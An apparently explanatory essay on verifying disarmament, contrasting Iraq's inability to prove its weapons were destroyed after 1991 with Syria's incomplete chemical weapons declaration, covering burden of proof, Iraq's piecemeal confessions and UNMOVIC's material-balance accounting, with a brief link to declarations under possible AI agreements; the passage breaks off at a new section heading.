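# Iraq's Unprovable Disarmament and Syria's Incomplete Chemical Declaration: Burden of Proof, False Reassurance and AI Agreements

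## What did Iraq and Syria each have to prove, and to whom?

Iraq, after the 1991 Gulf War, and Syria, after a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, each came under an international order to give up banned weapons and let inspectors confirm it. Iraq's order covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, while Syria's covered only chemical weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991, and inspectors supervised the destruction of large quantities of others over the next few years. But Iraq could not prove that nothing was left, and a US-led coalition invaded in 2003. In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of the declared chemical stockpile, but the government had not declared all its chemical weapons, and inspectors found some of the undeclared ones only in May 2026.

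In both countries, inspectors could check what the government showed them, but it was much harder to know whether they had been shown everything. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would have the same problem if it asked a government or company to list, say, all its computing centres.

### How verified disarmament works

In January 2003, Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, told the UN Security Council how disarmament usually works. The state first hands over a declaration, which is a formal list of its weapons, materials, sites and past activities. Inspectors then check the declaration on the ground by counting shells, taking samples and reading records. Next they supervise the destruction of the weapons, and long-term monitoring follows to catch any attempt to start again. *More Work Remains on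 Iraqi Disarmament, Blix Says* (2003) prints his statement in full.

Each step depends on the one before it. Inspectors can witness the destruction only of weapons that someone has told them about or that they have found themselves, so a weapon missing from the declaration may well be neither counted nor destroyed.

A declaration is accurate if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. It can be accurate without being complete. Suppose a state keeps the same number of shells in each of ten warehouses but declares only five of them, giving the correct address, shell type and number of shells for each. Inspectors could visit all five, find no mistakes and watch every shell there burn, and the state would still have half of its shells.

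An inspector can test whether a state's list is accurate by visiting the places on it, but testing whether the list is complete requires information the state did not put there, such as a supplier's invoice, a defector's account or a factory log that shows how many shells should exist.

### Iraq: under sanctions until the Council was satisfied

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council embargoed nearly all trade with Iraq in response. After a coalition drove the Iraqi army out, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

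Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear-weapon-usable material, along with the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. It had to admit inspectors to the sites it declared and to any others they chose. It also had to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to the inspectors for destruction, and it could destroy its missiles itself only with inspectors present. Later in 1991 Iraq destroyed weapons without inspectors present, which broke these terms even if every weapon was gone.

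The Council assigned inspection of the chemical, biological and missile programmes to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and inspection of the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It allowed forty-five days to draw up a plan and another forty-five after the plan's approval to carry out the inspections and the handover, but inspectors were still at work more than seven years later.

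The embargo was the penalty, and under paragraph 22 of the resolution its ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation fund for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that Council members came to read that paragraph as calling for reports from UNSCOM and the IAEA first. So Iraq had to persuade the inspectors and then the Council, where any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) could keep the ban in force by withholding its agreement.

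The burden of proof is the rule that says which side loses if the facts stay uncertain. Under Resolution 687 that side was Iraq.

Even proof of disarmament might not have ended the sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that her government opposed lifting them automatically once Iraq had disarmed. *Iraq*, a chronology by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, describes this position as contradicting Resolution 687 and removing Iraq's only incentive to cooperate. It may not have been the only incentive, since Iraq also faced repeated threats of air strikes, but a government that expects sanctions to continue whatever evidence it provides has less reason to provide any.

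Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, hours before three days of American and British air strikes. A year later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, and offered Iraq a smaller reward. The Council would suspend most of the sanctions, for 120 days at a time, after UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported 120 days of Iraqi cooperation "in all respects". The inspectors would judge cooperation partly by progress on "key remaining disarmament tasks". If either body later reported that cooperation had stopped, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise, so a divided Council would again leave Iraq under sanctions.

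The offer had weak support and vague terms. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999), and the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out that the Council had left both key phrases to be defined later. The resolution promised that each task would be "clearly defined and precise", but UNMOVIC was not due to list the tasks until it had started work in Iraq, and Iraq kept it out for nearly three years. Blix presented a draft with twelve tasks to the Council on 19 March 2003, the day the war began.

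The Council adopted a third resolution, Resolution 1441, by fifteen votes to none on 8 November 2002. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) gives the text with a commentary. The Council declared that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations, a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end an agreement, and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had thirty days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration. False statements or omissions, coupled with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. Inspectors could go anywhere and interview anyone in private. They were to report any failure to comply to the Council, which would meet at once. The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

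The Arms Control Association noted that even after voting for the text, Council members still read it differently on who would decide when those consequences were due. According to its *Disarming Saddam*, Colin Powell, Albright's successor, announced on 19 December 2002, without waiting for a joint finding, that the gaps in Iraq's new declaration were "another material breach".

Resolution 1441 also required Iraq to cooperate "actively", which Blix told the Council he took to mean cooperation on substance as well as process. Iraq was by then cooperating on process, letting inspectors into every site they asked to see. "It is not enough to open doors," he said. To cooperate on substance, Iraq had to present banned items for destruction or supply evidence that none remained. A government hiding weapons could have met this demand by producing them. If Iraq had none left, it could offer only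 evidence, and it had destroyed many of its weapons without a witness.

The main dates for Iraq:

- **3 April 1991:** The Security Council adopts Resolution 687.
- **18 April 1991:** Iraq submits its first declarations, which it later revises several times.
- **1991:** Iraq secretly destroys much of its banned stock.
- **August 1995:** Hussein Kamel, who had directed the weapons programmes, defects. Iraq then releases hundreds of thousands of pages of documents.
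- **16 December 1998:** Inspectors withdraw.
- **17 December 1999:** The Council adopts Resolution 1284 and creates UNMOVIC.
- **8 November 2002:** The Council adopts Resolution 1441.
- **27 November 2002:** Inspections resume.
- **7 December 2002:** Iraq submits a declaration of some 12,000 pages.
- **18 March 2003:** Inspectors withdraw again. The war begins the next day.

### Syria: no penalty until the Council agreed on one

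Syria's obligations came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance. A state that joins has thirty days to make the declarations set out in the OPCW's *Article III*. It must give the location and a detailed inventory of all its chemical weapons. It must also list every production plant it has had since 1 January 1946, every transfer of weapons or production equipment since then, and the laboratories and test sites built or used mainly for developing chemical weapons. A state may leave out only a few things, such as weapons that it buried before 1977 and that are still in the ground.

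A state's declaration must therefore be complete, but routine inspections have a narrower aim. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspections of declared weapons are meant to confirm the "accuracy" of the declaration. At the destruction stage, inspectors confirm the identity and quantity of the stocks, and then that "these stocks have been destroyed". Neither passage mentions completeness. The Convention provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, but one member state must request them against another.

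The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave its inspectors more than this in Syria. It adopted its decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (EC-M-33/DEC.1), on 27 September 2013, before the Convention had formally entered into force for the country. Syria had seven days to supply the names and quantities of its chemicals, the types of its munitions and the coordinates of its sites, and thirty days to submit its full declaration. It had to destroy its production and filling equipment by 1 November and eliminate all chemical weapons material in the first half of 2014. Inspectors could enter "any and all sites". They also had to visit any site that another member state linked to the programme, unless the Director-General thought a visit unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter.

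On the same day, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which made these terms binding on Syria and added a right of access to individuals. The inspectors' powers on paper were therefore close to those of UNMOVIC, but they could use them to find a hidden store only if somebody knew where to look.

Several bodies share the job of judging whether a state has complied, as Trapp (2019) describes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, establishes the facts. The Executive Council assesses them and can ask a state to put things right. If the state fails to do so, the Conference of all member states can restrict its rights. Only the Security Council can authorise force. Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for thirteen years, adds that the Convention is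 rather vague about who finally determines that a state has broken it. Some negotiators wanted to leave this to each government. Trapp infers that the Executive Council has the power, because the voting rules let it decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

So only the Security Council could impose a real penalty. In paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, the Council "decides" to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the chapter on sanctions and force, if Syria fails to comply. The paragraph names no measure, so the Council would have had to agree on one in a new vote, which Russia, Syria's ally, could veto. *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), the United Nations' summary of the meeting, records what the American and Russian ministers said on the night of the vote. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said that the Syrian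 government carried the burden of meeting the terms, while Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that the Council had not adopted the text under Chapter VII and that violations must be "100 per cent proven".

Lavrov's standard appears nowhere in the resolution, but it mattered because Russia, which had a veto, had announced how much proof it would ask for. Syria owed a complete declaration, just as Iraq had, but in practice anyone who wanted Syria punished had to prove that its declaration was false. The UN embargo on Iraq would stay in force until the Council agreed to end it, while Syria would face no such embargo unless the Council agreed to impose one. Continued uncertainty about the facts therefore hurt Iraq but not Syria. Politics explains this difference at least as much as legal drafting does, since Iraq had just lost a war and had no protector on the Council willing to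 go as far as Russia would for Syria.

The main dates for Syria:

- **21 August 2013:** A chemical attack kills civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus.
- **14 September 2013:** Russia and the United States agree on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria accedes to the Convention the same day.
- **19 September 2013:** Syria gives the OPCW its first list of agents, munitions and sites.
- **27 September 2013:** The OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council adopt their decisions.
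- **14 October 2013:** The Convention enters into force for Syria.
- **15 November 2013:** The Executive Council sets detailed requirements for the destruction.
- **2014:** The declared stockpile leaves the country.
- **December 2024:** The government of Bashar al-Assad falls.
- **May 2026:** Inspectors find chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared.

### Four possible outcomes

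A state ordered to disarm has either done so or kept weapons, and other governments either believe that it has disarmed or do not. They are mistaken in two of the four possible outcomes, when they disbelieve a state that has disarmed or believe one that has kept weapons.

| | Others treat the state as disarmed | Others treat the state as armed |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has disarmed** | Justified confidence | **False alarm:** Iraq in 2003 |
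| **The state is still armed** | **False reassurance:** Syria after 2014 | Justified suspicion |

Both countries started with banned weapons and were known to have them, as the Security Council knew of Iraq's in April 1991. Iraq's own forces and the inspectors then destroyed Iraq's weapons, but no inspector had watched the secret part of the destruction. Iraq therefore never convinced the Council that it had disarmed, and it stayed under sanctions until the invasion. Syria came to be treated as disarmed in 2014, when its declared stockpile was gone, although it had not fully disarmed and never did.

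Iraq had disarmed almost entirely, but not completely. Blix reported in January 2003 that inspectors had found some chemical rocket warheads in a bunker, and Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. The reassurance about Syria was also partial, because the OPCW later recorded gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration as formal "outstanding issues" while Assad was still in power.

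## Why did Iraq destroy its weapons in secret, and why did it go on looking guilty?

When the inspections began in 1991, Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, expected them to be brief and the sanctions to last three years at most. Former officials said so to the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. Its final report, published in 2004, is usually called the Duelfer report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. Saddam recorded many of his private meetings, and the invading forces captured the tapes, so historians can check such testimony against them.

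### Destroying the evidence along with the weapons

Iraq's first declarations covered only part of its missiles and chemical weapons, and they left out its biological and nuclear weapons programmes altogether. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, wanted Iraq to declare only what foreigners already knew. "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already," he told the scientist who was preparing the nuclear declaration. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States an excuse to attack. Pauly (2025) reconstructs these decisions from the tapes, memoirs and later CIA studies in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion*.

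Iraqi forces hid the rest. The Special Republican Guard, part of Saddam's own security apparatus, looked after missiles, uranium enrichment equipment and technical documents. But the inspectors were far more thorough than Saddam had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of the undeclared weapons.

Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down some of the equipment. According to an UNSCOM briefing reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had declared 48 working missiles and held back 85, along with more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological ones.

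Resolution 687 required Iraq to hand these weapons over to inspectors. Doing so would have produced the proof that Iraq later lacked, but it would also have meant admitting that the April declarations were false. Steve Coll, an American journalist, used the tapes for *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a history of Saddam's dealings with Washington. In an interview, *Steve Coll on Saddam Hussein and the Limits of American Power* (2024), by Marquis, Coll and Patja, he suggests two more motives for destroying the weapons in secret. Saddam would have found it humiliating to have foreigners take his arsenal apart on live television. He also thought that if the inspectors searched and found nothing, France and Russia would help him get the sanctions lifted.

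According to a CIA study that Pauly quotes, Iraq hoped to make its denials "correct in a legalistic sense". Destroying the hidden weapons would make its claim to have none true, but the plan could work only if nobody asked what had happened to them.

In November 1997 Iraq told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records, because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". The CIA concluded that Iraq had also got rid of existing records that could have supported its account, and Iraq hid others. Some of the hidden papers showed how much Scud missile propellant Iraq had used up or destroyed, which the inspectors wanted to know. But they would also have revealed that Iraq had been making its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, which it had not admitted. Records showing that a weapon was gone often also exposed something else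 Iraq had lied about.

Saddam seems to have thought of the secret destruction as a concession. On a tape from August 1991 he complains that he has given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq had not told any foreign government about the destruction, so none could have rewarded him for it.

Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons. Even then Iraq tampered with the evidence, adding pieces of destroyed weapons to some sites and removing them from others. The UNSCOM briefing describes two false accounts that aerial photographs contradicted. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 special missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, and it produced a document to prove it. A photograph of Nibai from that day showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed missile launchers at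 Bismayah in July 1991. Photographs again showed no activity there, and Iraq then changed the date to October. It had coached the staff whom UNSCOM interviewed to support the July story, and it kept this up until August 1997.

UNSCOM found that some of Iraq's other accounts of the destruction were correct. It also found that Iraq had held back some equipment from the destruction and hidden it, and that at least three banned missiles had survived the summer of 1991. The inspectors could therefore neither accept nor dismiss Iraq's story as a whole, and had to check it item by item.

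### One confession at a time

Iraq tended to admit something only when denying it had become pointless. The main cases up to 1995, taken mostly from Pauly, were these:

| Date | What Iraq admitted | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Plans for a uranium enrichment plant at Al-Furat, and the existence of a nuclear weapons research site at Al-Atheer | Inspectors presented evidence |
| March 1992 | Undeclared missiles and chemical weapons, which it said it had destroyed | UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons |
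| July 1995 | A biological weapons programme, but no filled weapons | UNSCOM presented evidence of a programme |
| August 1995 | Filled biological weapons, and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb in 1990 | Hussein Kamel defected |

In a taped meeting in May 1995, Saddam's advisers discussed how much to admit about Iraq's biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's latest report had pointed to a hidden programme. Aziz said that this had frustrated France and Russia, which wanted to ease the sanctions but "saw a large gap they could not fight". He wanted to admit the programme had existed so that the two countries could argue Iraq's case again. Kamel also favoured admitting some things but advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq did roughly what Aziz and Kamel had proposed.

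In early August Kamel fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. The Iraq Survey Group thought the main reason was probably a feud with Saddam's elder son, Uday. Within days Kamel was talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. He told them about biological warheads for Scud missiles, the bomb project of 1990 and a network of illicit suppliers in Europe. He also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections started, and that he himself had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed.

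The government in Baghdad had to guess what Kamel was saying. By 14 August an official had listed everything Kamel knew about and whether Iraq had declared it, and Iraq went on to disclose everything on the list. Officials boxed up documents, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, drove them to Kamel's chicken farm and locked them in a henhouse. On 18 August a security officer hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The government wanted to make it look as if only Kamel had been hiding things. He went home in February 1996 after Saddam apparently promised him a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

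The CIA later concluded that the chicken farm handover had been a real attempt to disclose Iraq's weapons work while saving face, and that Iraq had stopped large-scale concealment in 1995. At the time, though, the handover made the inspectors trust Iraq less. They had not suspected some of what it revealed, such as the extent of Iraq's work on biological bombs, missile warheads and spray tanks. They now knew that Iraq could keep a large secret for four years while they were in the country looking for it.

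Each confession therefore made it harder for Iraq to convince anyone the next time. Iraq had said several times that it had nothing more to declare, and each time this had turned out to be false. Confessing only to what others could prove did even more damage. A government that does this will keep quiet whether it has a hidden weapon that nobody has found or no hidden weapon at all, so inspectors can learn nothing from its silence. When Iraq said after 1995 that it had nothing left, which was by then very nearly true, inspectors had no reason to give the statement more weight than the earlier false ones.

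This still hurt Iraq in 2003. In his speech at the UN that February, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, cited an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell took this as proof that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later Pentagon study that found that he was wrong and that Iraq's attempts to cooperate sometimes backfired because of Saddam's record. The same order could come from an army hiding nerve agents or from one clearing out old references to weapons it no longer has.

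### Searching the bodyguards

After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much. The investigation led to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, an agency that had passed on orders about the hidden material. Inspectors asked to visit Saddam's palaces and more military sites.

These organisations also kept Saddam alive and in power. Duelfer, who was UNSCOM's deputy chairman in the 1990s, writes in a review of Coll's *The Achilles Trap* that Saddam saw the inspectors as a threat to his own security rather than to any hidden weapons, and that this was a major reason he restricted them. An inspector looking for hidden documents would want to know who guarded which building and how the guards received their orders, and so would somebody planning a coup or an air strike.

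Saddam had good reason to worry, because three successive American presidents, starting in May 1991, authorised the CIA to work for a change of government in Iraq, according to the interview by Marquis and colleagues. Geary (2024), reviewing *The Achilles Trap*, describes Coll's view that this policy undercut the inspections, because Iraqi officials came to see inspectors as part of the effort to overthrow Saddam and behaved in ways that looked like a cover-up. Geary, a CIA staff historian, finds the book convincing. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM.

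The quarrel over palaces and other sensitive sites led to an agreement between Iraq and the UN Secretary-General, which the Security Council endorsed in March 1998. By then Saddam had more or less given up on getting the sanctions lifted. He told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections on 5 August 1998 and suspended cooperation with the UN's monitoring on 31 October. That month President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to remove Saddam. Iraq backed down on 14 November under the threat of air strikes and then reversed itself again. The inspectors left in December and did not return for nearly four years.

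Fear for Saddam's safety explains these last three years well, but it explains the earlier ones much less. When Iraq blew up its missiles in the summer of 1991 and kept no records, UNSCOM had not yet begun to search the security services. Saddam's bodyguards also had nothing to gain from a false date for the destruction of some launchers.

### Afraid to confess

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has an explanation that fits the earlier period better. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraq's leaders were stuck because revealing more made the sanctions less likely to end, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. A state that had never cheated would not have this problem, but Iraq had it even after the weapons were gone because it still had past cheating to reveal.

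The tapes support this. In the May 1995 meeting, for example, Iraq's leaders argue about how much to admit and how France, Russia and the United States will react. Pauly makes a related argument about the governments threatening Iraq. A threat works only if the target believes that the punishment will stop when it complies, and Iraq's leaders did not believe this. Pauly calls the difficulty of making both the threat and the promise to stop believable the "assurance dilemma".

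Kamel's defection comes close to testing whether Iraq was holding out because the threats against it were too weak. If so, Iraq should have opened up when the threats got stronger, but in the summer of 1995 they were getting weaker. The Security Council had offered to let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, and the CIA assessed that international support for the sanctions was dwindling. Then in August the inspectors suddenly knew much more, or at least Saddam had to assume that they did. He now had little to lose by confessing, and he confessed. One case cannot settle the matter, and a government that really was hiding weapons might also have confessed to whatever Kamel could reveal and kept quiet about the rest. Outsiders at the time could not tell whether Iraq was doing that.

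Braut-Hegghammer's account also covers officials who disobeyed orders. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, the notice for a seminar she gave, points out that Iraqi officials went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. The coaching of witnesses about the missile launchers, which lasted another two years, may be an example of such disobedience, although it could equally have been government policy. In a later seminar, *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) argues that the government still had far more trouble controlling its subordinates in 2002 and 2003 than anyone outside realised.

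Geary notes Coll's finding that, months before the invasion, members of Saddam's inner circle did not know, or did not believe, that he had destroyed the weapons. According to Duelfer, Saddam himself once wondered whether the Americans might be right and somebody had kept weapons without telling him. People in that position cannot give inspectors confident and consistent answers, even if they want to.

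Pauly thinks that Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on mismanagement inside Iraq, because Washington also failed to recognise real disclosure after 1995. But the two explanations are compatible. Iraq's leaders were afraid to confess and gave confused orders to their officials, who were afraid of them.

### Did Saddam want Iran to think he was still armed?

A better-known explanation is that Saddam deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq still had the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and he believed that chemical weapons had stopped the Iranian army from overrunning his forces. If he proved that the weapons were gone, Iran would know too. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the chapter of the Duelfer report about Saddam's aims, says that he publicly acted as if Iraq still had the capability while trying to satisfy the UN, and that he never resolved the contradiction. The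 Iraqi Perspectives Project, a Pentagon study based on captured records and interviews, also treated this motive as significant.

The evidence in the Duelfer report is thin, though. It comes largely from prisoners, who were worried about prosecution. The report warns that they often shifted the blame or repeated what their interrogators already knew. One of the main witnesses was Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had overseen the gassing of Iraqi Kurds. He said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak but never discussed deception as a policy. Elsewhere the same chapter uses al-Majid as its example of a prisoner who talked a lot and revealed almost nothing. The chapter also says that no Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an imminent danger at any time between 1991 and 2003.

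Pauly found no new support in the captured records for the theory that Saddam left doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. The tapes show Saddam trying to persuade people that he had disarmed, including people who had no contact with Iran. In 1998, about a week before he halted the inspections, he told his advisers he was afraid they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said. The theory also doesn't fit the biological programme well, because Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had one, and a programme it denied would have done little to frighten Iran.

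The tapes are imperfect evidence of Saddam's motives because, as Coll warned in his interview with Marquis and colleagues, Saddam was nearly always performing, even among his closest associates. He may have had reasons he never said aloud, and a wish not to look weak in front of Iran could well have been one of them. That wish probably made him more reluctant to let inspectors see the state of his defences. But the fear of confessing better explains why Iraq lied about its past to the people who could end the sanctions.

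Coll's main addition is that Saddam assumed the CIA was good at its job and must have worked out that he had no weapons. He therefore saw Washington's accusations as an excuse for keeping the sanctions and thought it pointless to offer evidence against them, which helps explain why he did not try harder to prove his case. This is hard to reconcile with the scramble of August 1995, when his government plainly believed that Kamel could tell the Americans things they did not know. Perhaps Saddam thought the CIA knew what he had now but not everything he had done before, though the sources do not settle this.

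### Could Iraq have done more to help itself?

Iraq could have done much more to prove it had disarmed, especially before 1996. It could have blown up its missiles in front of inspectors, as the Security Council had ordered. If it insisted on destroying them alone, it could have taken photographs and kept lists of serial numbers. When it admitted the destruction in 1992, it could have told the truth about the dates and left the debris where it was. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's scientific advisers, later told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision to destroy the weapons unilaterally had done Iraq as much harm as the decision to invade Kuwait.

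Iraq also passed up steps that would have required very little of it. In 1991 the Security Council told it to pass a law banning future work on these weapons. Iraq did so only in February 2003, a month before the war.

One reason for Iraq's reluctance may have been that Saddam hoped to restart the weapons programmes one day. Several of his officials thought he did. His secretary wrote that in 1991 Saddam told scientists to "preserve plans in their minds", and two scientists recalled a 1993 speech in which Kamel promised that the programmes would resume and grow once the inspectors had gone. The Iraq Survey Group found no written plan to restart them, and a former scientific adviser who expected Saddam to do so admitted that he had never heard Saddam say it outright. Still, people who wrongly believed in the 1990s that Iraq had kept its weapons may have been right to suspect its intentions.

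It is less clear that honesty would have ended the sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, said afterwards that his approach could only work if a disarmed Iraq could expect the sanctions to end, and that American leaders were politically unable to lift them. Albright's speech in 1997 made this more or less official. The United States also had no private channel for telling Saddam anything different. Coll found a record of a telephone call in which Clinton told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he would call Saddam himself if he didn't think his opponents in Congress would attack him for it.

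Iraq's share of the blame therefore falls over time. Up to 1995, France and Russia were looking for reasons to ease the sanctions, and Aziz told Saddam that Iraq's own denials were getting in their way. A full account in 1991 or 1992 might not have won over Washington, but it would have given Iraq's friends on the Council grounds to argue for easing the sanctions. After 1996, Iraq had much less to gain by telling the truth. It was also less able to prove it, since nobody could go back and photograph the explosions of July 1991.

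## How did inspectors work out what was missing in Iraq?

Nobody outside Iraq had watched the secret destruction of 1991, so inspectors had to infer what was missing from what Iraq had bought, what its factories could make, what its army had fired and what was left to count. On 6 March 2003, about two weeks before the war, UNMOVIC's inspectors completed a 173-page report on their progress, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). They had started with about 100 open questions, which they grouped into 29 "clusters", each about a weapon, an agent or a type of equipment. For each cluster they set out Iraq's account, UNSCOM's findings, their own view of what was still open, and a list of things Iraq could do about it. In principle the lists also protected Iraq, because inspectors could not easily ask for more evidence once they had received what they had listed.

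### Made, minus used, minus destroyed

The inspectors' basic method was a material balance. They took everything Iraq had made or imported, then subtracted what it had used, what it had thrown away and what they knew had been destroyed. The remainder was "unaccounted for".

Mustard gas, a blistering agent that made up about 70 per cent of Iraq's chemical arsenal, is a simple example. The tonnages below come from UNMOVIC. Iraq declared the first three, and the fourth is the amount destroyed under UNSCOM supervision. The percentage errors are assumptions for illustration, small where inspectors were present and larger where they had little evidence beyond Iraq's own statements.

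| Mustard gas | Tonnes | Assumed error | Error in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made, 1982 to 1990 | 2,850 | 5% | 143 |
| Used in the war with Iran | −2,070 | 10% | 207 |
| Discarded during production | −100 | 10% | 10 |
| Destroyed under supervision | −596 | 1% | 6 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **84** | | **about 250** |

The 84 tonnes fit UNMOVIC's own list of gaps quite well. UNMOVIC could not account for up to 550 artillery shells and up to 450 aerial bombs filled with mustard, which together would have held about 80 tonnes.

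But when one large number is subtracted from another, the errors in both affect the remainder. If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, here about 250 tonnes. This standard error, the typical amount by which the remainder could be wrong, is three times the remainder itself. Iraq could have had no mustard left, or several hundred tonnes.

Nearly all of the total error comes from the figures for production and wartime use in the 1980s, before the inspections began, so watching the destruction more closely would hardly have helped. To detect 84 tonnes at twice the standard error, inspectors would have had to know both figures to within about 1.2 per cent.

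The figures were much less precise than that. In the historical appendix to the same document, UNMOVIC puts Iraq's declared wartime use of mustard at about 1,800 tonnes instead of 2,070, and the 270-tonne difference is three times the size of the remainder. Across all its chemical agents, Iraq declared that it had used "about 80%" of the 3,315 tonnes it had put into weapons. Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* converts this into 2,652 tonnes, but an error of one percentage point would change that total by 33 tonnes.

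UNSCOM had tried to get round the problem by starting later. In UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, an annex to its report of January 1999, it began with the 127,941 filled and empty munitions that Iraq said it had in January 1991, and it tried to trace each group:

- **56,281 that survived the Gulf War.** Inspectors supervised the destruction of about 40,000 of these and accounted for nearly all the rest, most of which Iraq had converted into ordinary explosive shells.
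- **41,998 that Iraq said coalition bombing had destroyed.** UNSCOM accepted this for about 34,000, although the wreckage was often too badly damaged to count.
- **29,662 that Iraq said it had destroyed secretly.** UNSCOM accepted this for about 13,660. Iraq said it had melted down most of the others, and it showed inspectors metal ingots, from which they could not tell how many rockets had gone into the furnace.

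This shorter balance leaves out the war with Iran, but only by accepting Iraq's own figure for the opening stock. UNSCOM acknowledged this in the main report, which the Security Council circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The balance could therefore have come to zero even if the declaration was incomplete.

Some of the balances were negative. Iraq's figures implied that it had no thionyl chloride left, yet inspectors destroyed 282 tonnes of this precursor for mustard and nerve agents. They also counted 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had declared 6,880. Handing over more than it had declared would not have helped Iraq hide weapons, so these surpluses suggest that its records were simply poor. From the same records, UNSCOM calculated that 2,422 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, another precursor, should have been left over,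 but inspectors had destroyed 650. The difference of 1,772 tonnes was one of the largest gaps on UNMOVIC's list. Iraq said this amount had spoiled in storage, and UNMOVIC thought that the documents and the chemical's properties supported this "to some extent".

### The air force's bombs

In July 1998 UNSCOM inspectors found an air force document that listed the chemical bombs Iraq had dropped during the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it back from the chief inspector and did not give it to the UN until late 2002. The document listed about 13,000 bombs, but Iraq had declared about 19,500. UNMOVIC put the difference at 6,526 bombs, enough to hold roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent, most of it mustard.

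If the air force had dropped fewer bombs in the 1980s than Iraq declared, more should have been left in 1991 than Iraq declared. UNSCOM concluded that the document invalidated the starting point of its whole account of Iraq's chemical weapons.

The estimate was based on two conflicting Iraqi accounts, neither supported by full records. Iraq said they differed because an officer compiling the list in 1995 had left out three airbases, whose records were destroyed after rebels or troops occupied the bases in 1991.

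UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation when the 2003 war began. The explanation could at least be checked, because delivery records for the three bases should have added up to roughly the 6,526 missing bombs. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and whereabouts, and for records of chemical weapons use from every military organisation. It also needed to know what had happened to leftover bombs when the fighting with Iran stopped. Some unused munitions went back to the Muthanna factory in 1988, but UNMOVIC (2004) wrote that it did not know whether all of them had.

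### The missing shells

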